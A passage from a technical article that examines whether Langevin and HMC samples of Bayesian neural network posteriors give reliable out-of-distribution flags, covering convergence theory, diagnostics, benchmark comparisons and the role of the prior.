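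With smaller outer weights, such as 1/100 for each of the 100 units, the loss at the threshold may be non-convex, and the new theorem is needed. It bounds the squared total variation distance after $k$ steps by a multiple of $C_P/\sqrt k$, so the number of steps needed grows with $C_P^2$. Kumar and colleagues prove that $C_P$ is finite but call bounding it an open problem, and they add that generic upper bounds are exponential in the dimension. Because they give no value for $C_P$, a developer cannot tell how long to run the sampler. If $C_P$ were known, the theorem would certify the score on every input, for the posterior over the inner weights given the outer ones.

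McDonald and Barron's log-concave coupling, described in the previous section, also fixes the outer weights but gives explicit conditions. Because it draws only from log-concave distributions, it samples all the posterior's modes in the right proportions, which a guarantee in Fisher information cannot ensure. A flag computed from enough of these samples would agree with the exact posterior's flag except near the threshold. The remaining obstacle is that the theorem requires an enormous network.

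*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash et al., 2026) analyzes continuous-time Langevin dynamics, started from the prior, for networks with several hidden layers, all of them trained. The proof avoids the log-Sobolev constant because it usually deteriorates exponentially as the noise decreases. Instead, it bounds the divergence between the distribution of the weights and the prior at all times, so properties that hold with very high probability under the prior persist throughout training. One such property is that small changes to the weights can move the outputs on the training examples independently, which lets the gradient keep reducing the loss.

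The expected training loss provably falls exponentially to a small floor. For regression with squared loss, this result covers the true posterior if the label noise is small enough. The width of each layer must then grow at least like $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so 1,000 examples require on the order of a million units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This theorem bounds the loss, not the distance to the posterior. The expected loss can be low even when all the samples are the same network, in which case the mutual information is zero on every input. In the double-well example, a sampler stuck in one well has the same expected training loss as the exact posterior, so no bound on the loss could distinguish the two, even though the stuck sampler's flag does not fire.

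## How close samplers come to the posterior in practice

None of these theorems certifies a Langevin run over all the weights of a network of ordinary size. A developer could instead try to measure the sampler's error by sampling the same posterior with a far more accurate algorithm and comparing the predictions. The accurate algorithm needs enormous computation, and someone still has to show that its samples are right.

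### A reference run with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues ran this experiment in 2021 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the surface defined by $V$. To draw a sample, it gives the particle a random velocity, follows its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. The accept-or-reject test removes the error from finite steps, and each step uses the full gradient, which avoids minibatch error. In the limit of a long run, the samples follow the exact posterior.

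Their main test used a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and swapped the ReLU activation for a smooth one, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They also trained without randomly altered copies of the images, because the likelihood is not clearly defined when they are included. The results therefore apply to this modified network, not the usual version.

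HMC needs small steps to keep its acceptance rate up. In short trial runs, the average acceptance probability was 72 percent at a step size of $10^{-5}$ and 12.5 percent at a step size fifty times larger. With the smaller step, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step read the whole training set. The team ran three chains (independent runs from different starting weights) of 290 samples each, which comes to

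$$3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million}$$

passes through the data. Ordinary training of the same network took 500. One sample took about an hour on 512 specialised chips. Izmailov and colleagues present HMC as a research tool and call it impractical for most applications.

### R-hat and what it can miss

To check convergence, they compared the chains using a statistic called $\hat R$ ("R-hat"). It can be computed for any single quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability. Take $C$ chains of $S$ samples each. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $b$ the variance of the chains' averages. Their definition then simplifies to

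$$\hat R = \frac{S-1}{S} + \frac{C+1}{C}\cdot\frac{b}{W}.$$

If all chains cover the same distribution, their averages nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. Chains stuck in different regions have different averages, which raises $\hat R$.

About 91 percent of the predicted probabilities for the CIFAR-10 test images had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. For a second network, which classified film reviews, the figure was 98 percent. The results were worse for the weights. Most showed no sign of trouble, but some had very large $\hat R$ values, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

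A threshold of 1.1 is fairly loose for the inputs that matter most to a flag. With three chains of 240 retained samples, the chains can pass when the standard deviation of their averages is up to 28 percent of the standard deviation within a chain. For example, suppose the sampled networks disagree strongly about an image, and the probability of one class has a standard deviation of 0.4 within each chain. The chains' averages can then have a standard deviation of 0.11 and still pass.

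More seriously, $\hat R$ cannot reveal a region that no chain has entered. Suppose a posterior has two wells, and the left one holds 90 percent of the probability but attracts only one starting point in ten. Three chains will all miss the left well 73 percent of the time. The chains then agree, so $\hat R$ is close to 1 for every quantity.

No other diagnostic based on the samples can rule out a region that the chains missed and that holds most of the posterior. If we added a deep well to the potential somewhere the chains never went, a run with the same random numbers would take the same steps and produce the same statistics, even if the well held most of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues concede that there may always be undiscovered regions containing most of the probability.

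They offer some indirect evidence that barriers were not a serious obstacle. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. They also tested HMC on a regression problem with 120 data points in three separate intervals, where two chains from different starting points gave almost identical predictions, with low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty away from it. That test covers unfamiliar inputs, whereas the $\hat R$ values for the photographs come from ordinary test images.

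### SGLD's distance from the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used the HMC samples as a reference to measure how closely methods that need less computation reproduce the predictive distribution. "Agreement" is the share of images for which a method and HMC give the same class the highest probability. The total variation distance is between the two sets of class probabilities for each image, averaged over images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs degraded in 16 ways at various intensities. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined.

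| Method | Agreement, test images | Total variation, test images | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD with momentum | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
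| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

(Mean-field variational inference fits a bell curve to the posterior, with a separate variance for each weight and no correlations.)

SGLD comes fairly close to the HMC reference on ordinary test images. Its total variation distance from HMC exceeds the distance between HMC chains by 0.036, although each HMC chain made about 2,000 times as many passes through the data. On corrupted images the excess grows to 0.081, and SGLD favours a different class from HMC on 22 percent of them. The approximation is therefore worse on shifted inputs, where an out-of-distribution flag most depends on it. Corrupted photographs still show familiar objects, so the table does not measure the gap for objects that the network has never seen.

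Deep ensembles, which do not sample from the posterior, are about as close to HMC as SGLD is. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles are closer to HMC than SGLD is in total variation on the test images, but the distance they report is slightly smaller for SGLD (0.110) than for deep ensembles (0.115).

The first row also reveals uncertainty about where the true posterior lies, which limits how precisely readers can interpret the other rows. If each HMC chain had drawn independent samples from the whole posterior, an image on which the networks split evenly between two classes would add only about 0.03 to the average distance between chains. The measured average is 0.074 on test images and 0.133 on corrupted ones. Finite sample size alone is unlikely to explain these values, so probably either successive samples were correlated or the chains covered partly different regions.

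To assess flags, we need to convert these distances into errors in the score. With ten classes, the entropy inequality used for logistic regression limits the average error in predictive entropy to at most 0.85 bits when the average total variation distance is 0.110, and to 1.43 bits when it is 0.214. The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 3.32 bits, so these limits are too wide to settle most flags. The actual errors may be much smaller. On the test images, SGLD's entropies are distributed similarly to HMC's, though its predictions are slightly less confident overall, whereas deep ensembles are more confident than HMC. But two methods can have similar distributions of entropy and still rank individual images differently.

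SGLD's lower confidence fits the earlier analysis, in which minibatch noise widens the posterior mainly in directions that the data cover. On the bell curve, these runs' settings would inflate the variance roughly tenfold. The other problem in that analysis, slow movement in directions that only the prior affects, should matter less here. Each SGLD chain made 10,000 passes through the data, and the discarded first 1,000 are enough to reach more than 90 percent of the correct variance in such a direction. A run of only 100 passes would probably not match the distances in the table.

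The comparison also covers only averaged predictions. Mutual information depends on both the average and how confident the individual networks are. Two samplers can have the same average but differ completely in that confidence, as inputs A and B did in the first example. A small distance in the table is therefore evidence about predictive entropy but not mutual information.

### An objection to the reference

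*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still treats the HMC runs as a gold-standard reference posterior. Lucius Bushnaq disagrees in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a blog post written about four years after the experiment. He argues that the chains did not cover the posterior properly. Because the posterior is a distribution over weights, the chains have to mix in weight space, and agreement between their predictions is not enough. He suspects that they jumped rapidly between basins and spent too much time in small ones, when large basins should dominate because they contain far more weight settings.

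Part of his case is that a true Bayesian average should not generalise worse than ordinary training. The HMC average generalised worse only on corrupted images. On the ordinary test set it was 89.6 percent accurate, compared with 83.4 percent for a single trained network and 88.5 percent for the deep ensemble.

The mechanism he proposes is also doubtful. HMC's accept-or-reject test preserves the posterior, so a chain that moves freely between basins will, over a long run, spend the right share of its time in each. Wrong shares would be more likely if the chains rarely moved between basins, because their starting points would then determine which basins they visited. Izmailov and colleagues themselves consider a jump between isolated modes extremely unlikely, and think a chain reaches diverse solutions by moving through connected regions of high probability.

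The original paper had already responded to the main objection by arguing that developers use the predictions, which mix better than the weights. The symmetries of a network partly support this argument. Chains that settle in different reorderings of the same hidden units have very different weights and a large $\hat R$, yet they compute the same functions. Some weights can therefore be expected to have a large $\hat R$ even when no prediction is wrong.

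But reordering a network's hidden units does not change its predictions, so it cannot explain why predictions differ between chains. About 9 percent of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ of 1.1 or more, and one chain favoured a different class from the other two on 6 percent of test images. Izmailov and colleagues say they found no evidence of poor mixing in the space of predictions, which is too generous a reading of these figures. The runs are probably the best reference available for a network of this kind, but they do not give its exact posterior.

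### Sampling around a single solution

We can test a sampler without a reference run when theory gives the exact value of a quantity that the samples should reproduce. Hitchcock and Hoogland test sampling near one solution this way, using the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, the exponent of $\varepsilon$ described earlier. This coefficient measures how degenerate a minimum is. It equals $d/2$ for an ordinary minimum with $d$ weights and is smaller for a degenerate one.

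A sampler's output yields an estimate of $\lambda$. Let $L$ be the mean loss over $N$ training examples and $w_0$ the solution where the run begins. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N}{\log N}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,[L(w)] - L(w_0)\Big),$$

where the average runs over the sampled weights. The sampler's target here is a flattened posterior, in which the summed loss counts only $1/\log N$ as much as usual. An added Gaussian prior centred on $w_0$ keeps the samples nearby.

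The formula works because each direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it is, while a perfectly flat direction adds nothing. Sampler errors directly affect the estimate. If the sampled variance in one curved direction is 27 times too large, as in the SGLD example, that direction adds 13.5 instead of 0.5.

The true $\lambda$ is unknown for most networks, but recent theorems give it for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated such networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights and started each run at one of the most degenerate solutions. They also tested less degenerate solutions, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact value at those solutions is too hard to compute in larger networks. Each run took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500, on a data set of a million examples.

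They compared five samplers. The first is plain SGLD. The next two adjust the step size of each weight the way the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. The fourth is SGLD with momentum, and the fifth adds a "thermostat" that regulates the momentum to compensate for gradient noise.

All five samplers could achieve an average error near zero at some step size, but they differed in how reliably they did so. On the most degenerate solutions of large networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant share of its runs diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland plot these differences against step size and do not summarize them in a single number. The two adaptive samplers' advantage was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

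The ranking changed on the smallest networks, where the momentum and thermostat samplers did best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions there but underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated $\lambda$ at the less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this, but it may come from the bias that Rensmeyer and Niggemann found in samplers with adaptive step sizes.

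They also tried the samplers on a small language model, whose true coefficients are unknown. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned no number, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning. A developer who checks only whether the output looks plausible would miss such an error.

Even a perfect result on this benchmark would be weak evidence that a flag is reliable. Exactly flat directions add nothing to $\hat\lambda$, so a sampler can get the right value without exploring them, even if those directions affect the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark is also local by design, so it does not test whether a sampler visits different solutions in the right proportions.

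### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

The strongest recent samplers combine many short runs from different starting points. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train several networks in the ordinary way, then start a chain from each one, using the microcanonical dynamics described earlier. Each chain takes 50,000 tuning steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two full gradients per step. Each chain therefore uses 120,000 gradients, fewer than the HMC reference needed for two samples.

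The method omits the accept-or-reject test, which would force the steps to shrink as the number of weights grows. The team argues on practical grounds, without proving a bound, that a well-tuned step size makes the remaining bias smaller than the other errors. The method was up to ten times faster than ensembles based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses the length of each trajectory automatically, and its predictions and uncertainty estimates were equal or better.

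Sommer and colleagues extended the approach to much larger networks in their 2026 paper on minibatch gradients. The table gives results for the version that rescales the weights to even out the gradient noise.

| Network | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 16 units | under 1,000 | close to the full-gradient ensemble on three regression tasks |
| LeNet | 62,000 | works well, while the version without rescaling fails |
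| ResNet-7 | 428,000 | diverges at a fixed step size, competitive with an adaptive one |
| nanoGPT language model | 10.8 million | improves on the trained networks at every starting step size tried |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 91.4% accuracy, equal to cyclical SGLD; deep ensemble 90.0% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | 77.3% accuracy; cyclical SGLD 76.4%, deep ensemble 76.9% |

For the larger networks, the sampler also needs a safeguard. The safeguard tracks the error in a quantity that exact dynamics would conserve, and undoes any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile of recent values. Sommer and colleagues describe this as a replacement for the accept-or-reject test that takes little compute, but it has no random element and lacks that test's guarantee of preserving the posterior.

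They did check the sampler against exact answers on artificial ten-dimensional targets. One of these, the Rosenbrock target, has a narrow curved valley like that of the two-weight network. With correlated gradient noise, rescaling reduced the microcanonical sampler's squared bias in the second moments from 0.265 to 0.070. This made it only about as accurate as SGLD, whose squared bias was 0.074, although it had been clearly more accurate than SGLD on the Gaussian target. With full gradients, the squared bias was 0.0003.

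The results for neural networks in the table are predictive scores and do not measure distance from an HMC reference. On the regression tasks, the "gold standard" is the full-gradient ensemble of 2025, which has no accept-or-reject test. Sommer and colleagues say that the rescaled sampler entirely closes the gap to this ensemble when both make the same number of passes through the data. But on a data set on buildings' energy performance, the average log-density of the held-out labels was 2.02 for the minibatch sampler and 2.20 for the full-gradient one, a difference several times the variation between data splits.

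Good predictive scores are weak evidence that a sampler is close to the posterior. In the HMC experiment, SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes reached 89.63 percent accuracy and HMC reached 89.64 percent, yet they predicted different classes for 7 percent of the test images. A sampler can also improve its score by moving away from the posterior if the posterior's predictions are not the best available.

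Starting every chain from a trained network also brings back the problem of wrong shares, because training need not reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Running more chains does not correct this if they stay near their starting points, and Kobialka and colleagues found that their sampler stayed within distinct modes in smaller networks. They were encouraged that the predictive score levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, which shows that more chains of the same kind would hardly change it. Chains with the wrong shares would also produce a stable score, but from a different average of predictions. The score was also measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, where all the solutions may agree, so it could settle long before the predictions on unfamiliar inputs do.

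## Does the exact posterior's uncertainty single out unfamiliar inputs?

Even if the sampler were perfect and every computed score equalled the exact posterior's, the flag would still depend on premise 5, that this score is high on OOD inputs and low on familiar ones. D'Angelo and Henning examined this premise with models that allow exact inference. They found that whether it holds depends on the prior over functions, meaning which input-output functions are likely before any data arrive, given the architecture and the prior over weights.

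### The missing definition

Proving premise 5 requires a definition of an OOD input, and the obvious candidates have problems. One candidate definition treats an input as OOD if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Natural photographs probably occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Almost any noise moves a photograph off that surface, so this definition would make a slightly grainy picture of a cat OOD.

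Another candidate is a threshold on the probability density. For a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, centered at the origin with variance 1 in each dimension, nearly every draw has a length between 29 and 34. Yet the density is highest at the origin, about $e^{500}$ times its value at a typical draw. A density threshold would therefore classify the origin as familiar, although the distribution practically never produces anything near it. The typical set, a concept from information theory, avoids this problem, but D'Angelo and Henning note that a criterion based on it has to be applied to groups of inputs, not single ones.

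They settle for the earlier informal description of unfamiliar inputs as ones that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. They also point out that ordinary training gives no direct control over the model's behavior on such inputs, because the training loss only measures predictions on data from the training distribution. Any uncertainty elsewhere has to come from how the model extends what it has learned.

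### When the data settle the question everywhere

A thought experiment by D'Angelo and Henning shows that Bayesian inference alone does not produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In it, a model contains only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which disagree on every input. The data come from $g$ and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data rule out $h$, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, including far outside that range.

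For example, let $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1$, with label noise of standard deviation 0.5 and equal prior probabilities. After 20 examples with inputs between 0 and 1, the odds in favour of $g$ are typically around $10^{17}$ to 1. At $x = 1{,}000$ the exact posterior predicts 1,000 with practically no disagreement. This confidence is justified if the model's assumptions are right, but the input gets no flag even though it is far outside the range of the training data.

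A neural network can represent many functions that fit the data, and these may disagree elsewhere. This flexibility does not guarantee disagreement under the posterior, because the prior determines how much probability the disagreeing functions receive.

### Infinitely wide networks

Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, as noted earlier, if the prior variances of the weights shrink suitably with the width. A function $k(x,x')$, the kernel, then describes the whole prior over functions: it gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance of the output has an exact formula:

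$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ contains the values between pairs of training inputs. The first term is the prior variance at $x$, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The labels do not appear, so the score depends only on how well the training inputs cover $x$, as measured by the kernel.

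The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures coverage by distance:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is a length scale chosen by the developer. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces it only nearby. If an input lies at least $r$ length scales from all $N$ training points, the reduction is at most $N e^{-r^2}/\sigma^2$. With 1,000 training points and $\sigma^2 = 0.02$, every input more than 3.7 length scales from the data therefore keeps at least 94 percent of its prior variance. If OOD means "far from all training inputs", this proves half of premise 5, that the score is high on OOD inputs. Familiar inputs must also lie close enough to the training data to score low.

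D'Angelo and Henning explain the RBF result by comparing it with kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by adding up small bumps, one centered on each data point. The posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus the estimated density. The comparison is loose because it requires every bump to have a positive weight, and some weights can be negative. For example, with training inputs at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1 and a new input at 2, the training point at 0 has a weight of about $-0.34$.

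Networks with ReLU activations lead to a different kernel. For one hidden layer without biases, and with suitable scaling, it is

$$k(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\;\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The prior variance is $\|x\|^2$, so it grows with the length of the input, and the covariance depends on lengths and angles instead of distance. The table compares the posterior variances after a single training example at $(1,0)$, with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.02$.

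| New input | Distance from the training input | Variance, RBF | Variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| $(3,0)$ | 2 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

A ReLU network without biases outputs zero at the origin whatever its weights, so all such networks agree there. Tripling the input triples the output, so an example at $(1,0)$ also largely determines the output at $(3,0)$. Both properties come from the architecture, so a better sampler would only reproduce them more accurately. With biases, the networks no longer agree exactly at the origin, but the prior variance still grows with the squared length of the input.

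D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of failure with 50 training points arranged in two concentric rings. ReLU networks were not especially uncertain in the centre or in the gap between the rings, where there were no data, but a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel was. A wide network with cosine activations has nearly the same kernel as that Gaussian process for inputs of moderate length, so a developer can get the desired uncertainty by changing the activation function, at least in low-dimensional regression.

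### Networks of finite width

The kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed in advance, but a real network has finite width and can adapt its features to the labels. D'Angelo and Henning therefore sampled small networks with HMC, running five parallel chains of 5,000 steps on 20 data points from two clusters in the plane. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty maps looked like those of the corresponding Gaussian processes. When they treated the problem as classification, the sampled ReLU networks again agreed with one another in regions without training data, but networks with cosine activations did not.

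They compared these maps by eye, which only works in two dimensions. In the workshop paper that preceded this work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that limited computing power restricted their experiments to low-dimensional problems. The density argument for the RBF kernel also does not carry over directly to classification, where the posterior has no closed form.

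### Exact scores on handwritten digits

Gaussian processes allow exact inference on images too, if the task is regression. D'Angelo and Henning divided the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and labelled the two digits in each pair $-1$ and $1$. They trained on 1,000 images of one pair at a time and used the posterior standard deviation to detect either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing. The table gives averages over the five pairs. As before, detection is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

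| Kernel | Test accuracy | Detection of other digits | Detection of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, $\ell = 10$ | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The ReLU kernel detects clothing slightly better than any of the RBF kernels and detects the other digits about as well. This fits poorly with the paper's description of kernels like ReLU as unsuited to OOD detection. A posterior can therefore rank unfamiliar images well without the theoretical justification that the RBF kernel has in two dimensions.

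The RBF kernel loses its advantage because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some clothing pictures lie closer to the training digits than some test digits do. A short length scale leaves familiar test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one puts clothing inside it. The bound for distant inputs still holds, but it does not cover the clothing pictures close to the digits.

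None of these models has any sampling error, yet in more than a tenth of the comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar digit, the familiar one gets the higher uncertainty. So no threshold could flag all the unfamiliar digits without also flagging some familiar ones. Premise 5, in the strong form that a guarantee requires, is therefore false for these models and data sets.

### A possible conflict with accuracy

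Good generalisation may also conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted noisy points from a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 compared with 0.029), although the results varied considerably between runs. Because the periodic kernel extends the wave indefinitely in both directions, its uncertainty stayed low far from the data, while the RBF kernel's uncertainty rose.

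The conflict arises because prior knowledge improves predictions by ruling out functions, but many different functions must remain possible for them to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. How much this matters depends on what the flag is for. If the true function is periodic, the distant predictions are correct, so the conflict doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to catch errors. But if the pattern stops at the edge of the data, the model will be confident and wrong beyond it. A single example shows that the conflict can occur, but not that every improvement in accuracy weakens the flag.

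### Detection scores of the HMC reference

The HMC runs described in the previous section give the best available evidence about the posterior of a modern image network. Izmailov and colleagues used those samples to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images in CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They scored each image by the confidence of the averaged prediction, which is the probability of its most likely class, and treated low confidence as a sign that the image was unfamiliar.

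They compared HMC with deep ensembles and two specialised detectors. According to *SABRE* (2026), both detectors work on a network that has already been trained. ODIN rescales the network's outputs and slightly perturbs the input, which sharpens the confidence score. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. Its score is the squared distance from the features $f(x)$ to the nearest mean,

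$$\min_c\; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

which measures differences in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC is slightly better than the deep ensemble, but the Mahalanobis method is better than HMC on both collections, and much better on the house numbers. The HMC score ranks a random house number as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about one time in eight, and it does the same for a random CIFAR-100 photograph about one time in seven.

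These results do not prove that the exact posterior has the same weakness, because the HMC chains did not fully agree. They also concern only the confidence score, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information might separate the collections better, but it may also cause false alarms. For some ordinary test photographs, the networks in an HMC chain alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0, so these familiar images would have high mutual information.

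### Weights that keep their prior spread

The same HMC samples did unexpectedly badly on corrupted photographs, although they were among the most accurate on clean ones.

| Method | Accuracy, test images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

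SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes came closest to HMC's predictions, but it was less accurate on corrupted images than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that approximating the posterior more faithfully can make predictions less robust to such corruption.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cause. The corner pixels of every MNIST image are black, with intensity zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood. As in the logistic regression example, each of these weights therefore keeps its prior distribution if it is independent of the other weights under the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead drives these weights to zero, their most probable value under the prior.

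The difference shows when noise lights up the corners of a test image. Suppose that 100 such pixels have an intensity of 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.3. In a network drawn from the posterior, each first-layer unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.5.$$

A conventionally trained network has weights of zero there and ignores the corners.

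The companion paper extends the argument from black pixels to every linear combination of the inputs that stays constant across the training set. For a fully connected first layer with independent Gaussian priors on its weights and biases, the matching combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. A similar result covers convolutional layers, with small image patches in place of whole images. Izmailov and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected the conventionally trained network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

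This explains why deep ensembles, which average conventionally trained networks, hold up better. It less clearly explains SGLD's advantage, because by the previous section's estimate, those SGLD runs were long enough for weights in directions absent from the data to reach most of their prior spread.

The flag can still work on corrupted images where accuracy drops, because the random contributions that spoil the predictions also make the sampled networks disagree, and premise 5 relies on this kind of disagreement. The averaged prediction is uncertain and the input is flagged if the networks scatter over different classes, but not if the noise pushes most of them towards the same wrong class. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these cases.

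The mechanism also responds to the wrong features for some purposes. A digit with noisy corners is still easy to read, so a developer may consider a flag on it a false alarm. Conversely, a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may have ordinary colours and textures and activate no unusual direction in the first layer. It can still cause disagreement if it activates later units that were inactive throughout training, but the theorems on linear combinations do not guarantee that it will.

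### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that recovers much of the lost accuracy. They compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs and give the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is small. A direction in which the inputs never vary then has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. On digits and photographs, the prior brought the accuracy of Bayesian networks close to that of deep ensembles under many kinds of shift, but on photographs with altered contrast the Bayesian networks were still less accurate than a single trained network.

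Such a prior can weaken the flag. In the logistic regression example, an unfamiliar input of length 10 has a mutual information of 0.81 bits when the prior standard deviation in the absent direction is 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the mutual information to 0.14 bits, well below a threshold of 0.5. The networks now agree because the prior keeps their weights on the unfamiliar part of the input close to zero. A developer wants this if that part is harmless noise, but not if it indicates a new kind of object.

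Another possible remedy is a "cold posterior", which raises the posterior density to a power greater than 1 to concentrate it around the most probable weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that this considerably improved the HMC networks' resistance to noise. In the companion paper's tests with smaller networks, it helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. A cold posterior is also a different distribution from the posterior that the sampling theorems are about.

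A more direct approach is to choose the prior over functions first, for instance a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, and then find a prior over weights that reproduces it. The ridgelet prior, which Matsubara and colleagues published in 2021, does this with increasing accuracy as the network grows. D'Angelo and Henning point out that such methods need a set of inputs on which to match the two priors. In their illustration with a network of 3,000 hidden units, the match held only within the chosen region. To control the uncertainty on OOD inputs, the developer has to include them in that region, which requires knowing roughly where they will be. Doing so resembles training the detector on examples of the inputs it should flag.

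### Detection experiments with approximate posteriors

Several experiments nevertheless found that Bayesian methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single network. The result most favourable to Langevin sampling comes from *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Wang, Vicol and colleagues, 2018), which used 200 networks, sampled with SGLD and trained on MNIST, to detect letters in various fonts. The score was the share of networks that did not predict the most common class. SGLD reached 98 percent, compared with 88 percent for networks with randomly switched-off units and 64 percent for a single trained network. With mutual information as the score, SGLD reached 99.7 percent.

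Wang and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of the unfamiliar images by five, because a single ordinary network already detected the original images more than 90 percent of the time. The change made that network much worse at detecting them but hardly affected SGLD. This shows that SGLD detects extremely bright images well, but a simple check for pixel values outside the normal range would also catch many of them.

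Palacci and Hess (2018), in *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice*, also trained on digits and tested on letters. Standard SGD was very confident on the letters, while SGLD and two variants were much less so. Yet the Langevin chains were far from converged, with almost none of the weights settled into a stable distribution. SGD with a constant learning rate did about as well as the Langevin methods. The lower confidence therefore does not require accurate posterior samples. These results are consistent with Brosse and colleagues' finding that SGLD at practical step sizes behaves much like SGD.

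Raina and Schmah studied small training sets, where the data leave more weights undetermined and Bayesian averaging should help most. The table compares the entropy of a single network with the predictive entropy of a Bayesian one, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

| Training images | Accuracy, single / Bayesian | Detection, single | Detection, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
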